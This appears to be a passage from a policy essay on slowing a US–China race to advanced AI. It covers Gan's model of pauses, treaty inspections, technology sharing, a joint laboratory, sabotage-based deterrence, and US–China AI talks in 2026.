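The threat to restart the race must also be believable. When Gan used the scenario's own risks instead of the illustrative ones, a race from the start of the pause had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than restart, until six months of safety research had made a race more survivable. The agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When the risk of catastrophe from racing at full speed was 25 percent, the threat was believable from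 the beginning, but the agreement was worth so little that it failed almost immediately.

A quick response may be less urgent than it looks, because Gan assumes that a paused country has lost its position once its rival overtakes it. Yet even if the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. The shrinking response time matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

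Inspectors also need to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies finding hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of compute an agreement must detect gets smaller. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, while better hardware fits the same compute into smaller buildings. Developers may also learn to spread training across distant sites or ordinary consumer chips. In Gan's model, growing compute shortens the response time, so freezing both countries' chip stocks would stop it from shrinking, but better algorithms could start shortening it again.

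### Four ways to share control

A treaty with inspections is the most direct way to approximate a common rule. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

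In Gan's scenario, a mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent if it lasts one year and to 7 percent if it lasts two. These figures assume that the danger ends once one country completes takeoff. If the follower's project also continues to completion, the probability with a two-year pause is 79 percent. The treaty would therefore also have to govern what happens after the pause.

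Rival states have agreed to limit nuclear missiles and ozone-depleting chemicals, so an AI treaty is not hopeless. But inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets. A five-year pause would also be far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Negotiators could respond with shorter pauses, scheduled restarts and inspections that become stricter over time. They would also need a penalty for cheating. *Against racing to AGI* suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but finds few concrete proposals.

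Leaders could instead share their technology so that others have less reason to compete. In the RAND example, guaranteeing the second country 60 rather than 20 would halve the gain from accelerating, from 24 to 12. A cost of 15 would then be enough to make joint caution an equilibrium. Sharing could also keep smaller countries out of the race. A country with a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and development costs of 4, has an expected net gain of 6 from entering, so the leaders would have to offer it more than 6 to stay out.

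The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a similar bargain, in which most countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 shows that a country can accept help and later use what it learned to build what it had agreed to forgo. Leaders in the AI race could reduce this risk by offering access to AI services without handing over the models, though recipients might fear losing access once a leader had won. Payments could also tempt countries to start AI projects just to be paid to stop.

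A multinational laboratory would go further and have the main rivals build advanced AI together. Its managers would come closest to a global planner, because no member could win the prize at another's expense. Researchers from each country could watch the work from inside, and members could agree in advance how to divide the benefits. But pooling chips could speed up development unless the laboratory also had a speed cap. Members would still need inspections to rule out secret national projects, and their researchers could take what they learned back to those projects.

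In 1946, the United States proposed a similar idea for nuclear technology, an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union objected that the plan let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were in place. A country leading in AI would face the same objection if it asked others to submit to inspection before it gave up its lead.

The last design relies on threats instead of cooperation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. They would start with covert action or cyberattacks and keep missile strikes as a last resort. States would not need to trust one another or sign anything, and the threats might buy time for safety work when an agreement is out of reach.

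*Against racing to AGI* explains why deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects could go badly. Destroying a data centre does not destroy better algorithms, so progress would slow but probably not stop. If projects became secure against hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could start a war between nuclear powers. States might also build AI systems specifically to fight their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to war, but they consider cooperation much safer.

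### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. They held their first dialogue on the subject in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

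President Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the countries established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

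Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do little to expose a secret project, because it relies on each country to report its own incidents.

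Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions differed, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

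Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until they do, it is unclear what counts as a major military action or what an inspector could check. Even a detailed agreement would govern how armed forces use AI, not how fast AI is developed.

Competition continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

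### Slowing down alone

Without an agreement, a leader can still use part of its lead. If it halts in Gan's scenario, it has 12 months before the follower catches up, and the earlier limit on delay was meant to keep within that time. If it slows down without halting, it must devote at least about 0.85 percent of its compute to capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. A common rule for one country's developers would set that share at only 0.06 percent, and the follower would overtake after 13.6 months.

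Gan compared several policies for the leader while the follower races at full speed. The last two columns differ in whether the danger from the second country ends when the first completes takeoff:

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe probability, danger ends with first arrival | Catastrophe probability, both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 80% | 99% |
| **12-month pause, research compute moved to safety** | 29% | 94% |
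| **5% of compute for research, 25% for safety** | 41% | 86% |
| **2.5% for research, 5% for safety** | 57% | 83% |
| **Lag on research models** | 87% | 97% |
| **Monthly risk ceiling** | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling and the lag reduce the danger from the leader's own models, but they raise the total danger when the follower's models are counted too. Both rules slow the leader late in takeoff, which gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous levels as well. A minimum share for safety research and customers spreads the delay more evenly across takeoff. The best rule therefore depends on whether a foreign rival is also racing, and a government that ranked the rules by the danger from domestic models alone could choose one of the worst.

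The middle column applies only if whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country, perhaps by using its AI to shut down the rival project. This power is close to the decisive advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. If the leader lacks it, the follower's safety matters much more. In Gan's calculations, if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 percent probability after a 12-month pause would fall to 47 percent. A country that slows down alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety findings with its rival.

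The leader has reason to protect its findings about capability. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe pause from 12 to about 15 months, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent if the leader uses the extra time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, extends the pause to 13.5 months and lowers the probability to 24 percent. The two policies are not equally difficult, so this comparison does not show that security is a better investment than export controls. Publishing capability findings ended the race among domestic developers in Gan's earlier model, but here it would shorten the safe pause by helping the follower learn faster.

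### Whether a cap hands the race to China

David Sacks's warning that adversaries would catch up holds for some caps but not for caps in general. In Gan's scenario, the leader would lose its lead if it nearly halted for several years, or if it paused for a year when it was only a few months ahead. A leader that put 5 percent of its compute into research and 25 percent into safety would stay ahead throughout, and even at its narrowest the lead would take the follower 4.5 months to close.

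Sacks's argument also treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, so American developers that race also speed up their Chinese rivals. Gan derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the lead and the catch-up time, not from measurements. It implies that the follower's own research produces only as much progress as the leader could make with 1.7 percent of its compute. If that share were about 18 percent, the follower would catch up with a halted leader in 7.6 months, and the leader would lose its lead during a 12-month pause.

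It is also uncertain whether China is trying to win such a race. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review that found little sign of it in Chinese rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. That evidence is more than a year old, and China's policy may have changed since. In November 2026, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own advanced chips (AsiaOne). Chips are only part of the race, but a long lead in them would give the United States more room to slow down than Sacks suggests.

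Congress could write the law to relax the cap if assessors found that the American lead over China had fallen below a set number of months, and to restore it when the lead recovered. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so the assessors would need their own sources of intelligence and no financial ties to the companies. The law could also offer to tighten the cap if China accepted inspections and a matching limit, which would give Beijing a reason to join.
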